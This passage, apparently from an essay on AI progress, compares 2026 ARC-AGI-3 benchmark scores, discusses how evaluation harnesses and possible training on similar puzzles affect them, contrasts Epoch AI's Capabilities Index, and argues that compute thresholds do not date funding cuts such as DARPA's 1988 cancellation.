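| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | 0.43 | 5.1-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 1.68 | 3.9-fold |

In the Elo system, a fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount, so the scores in the last four rows rise like the win rate of a chess player who gains 190 to 300 points each time. These scores are not chances of winning, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it shows that the largest rises in percentage points can occur without a change in the underlying rate. When the record was still 7.8 percent, Alberto predicted that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year, simply by extending the trend.

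The progress was still very fast, and its cause is uncertain. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, while The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed the model after the games' format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less, and it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but don't prove that it happened.

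The same trained model can also score very differently depending on its harness, the software that passes it information about the game and carries out its moves. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and scored 7.8 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3 percent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old information. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain, but these two scores imply a fivefold one, so they may not cover the same games.

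GPT-6 Astra's scores varied even more. In the standard harness, where it could keep only its own notes, it scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort, for $48,000, and 62.7 percent at the highest, for $26,000. In a harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000. The better runs cost less because they needed fewer actions. Training compute was identical in all three, so a training threshold cannot explain the differences. Cost only imperfectly measures computation during the test, but it gives no sign that the better scores needed more of it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so small differences between these results deserve little weight.

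Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose much more evenly. The best score went from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives for the period since 2024. To calculate the index, Epoch AI assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, so a steep rise on one benchmark is compatible with steady growth overall.

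OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how much computation they used to train these models, so nobody outside the companies can plot the scores against training compute or tell whether a model crossed a compute threshold. The 2026 results do show that the same few months of progress can look abrupt on one measure and smooth on another.

### Why a threshold does not date a cut

A compute threshold separates the years when a method fails from the years when it succeeds. It does not explain when the AI winters began, because the methods were failing both when sponsors first funded them and when the winters started. Someone who knew in 1965 that success required the hardware of 2012 could have predicted a long disappointment, but would have had no reason to expect a funding cut in 1974 rather than 1970 or 1980.

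DARPA's vehicle is the clearest example, because its planners had estimated how much computing power it would need. The available computers were far below that threshold both when DARPA ordered the vehicle in 1984 and when it cancelled the project in 1988. The shortage helps explain why the vehicle was slow, but not why DARPA cancelled it in 1988 rather than earlier or later.
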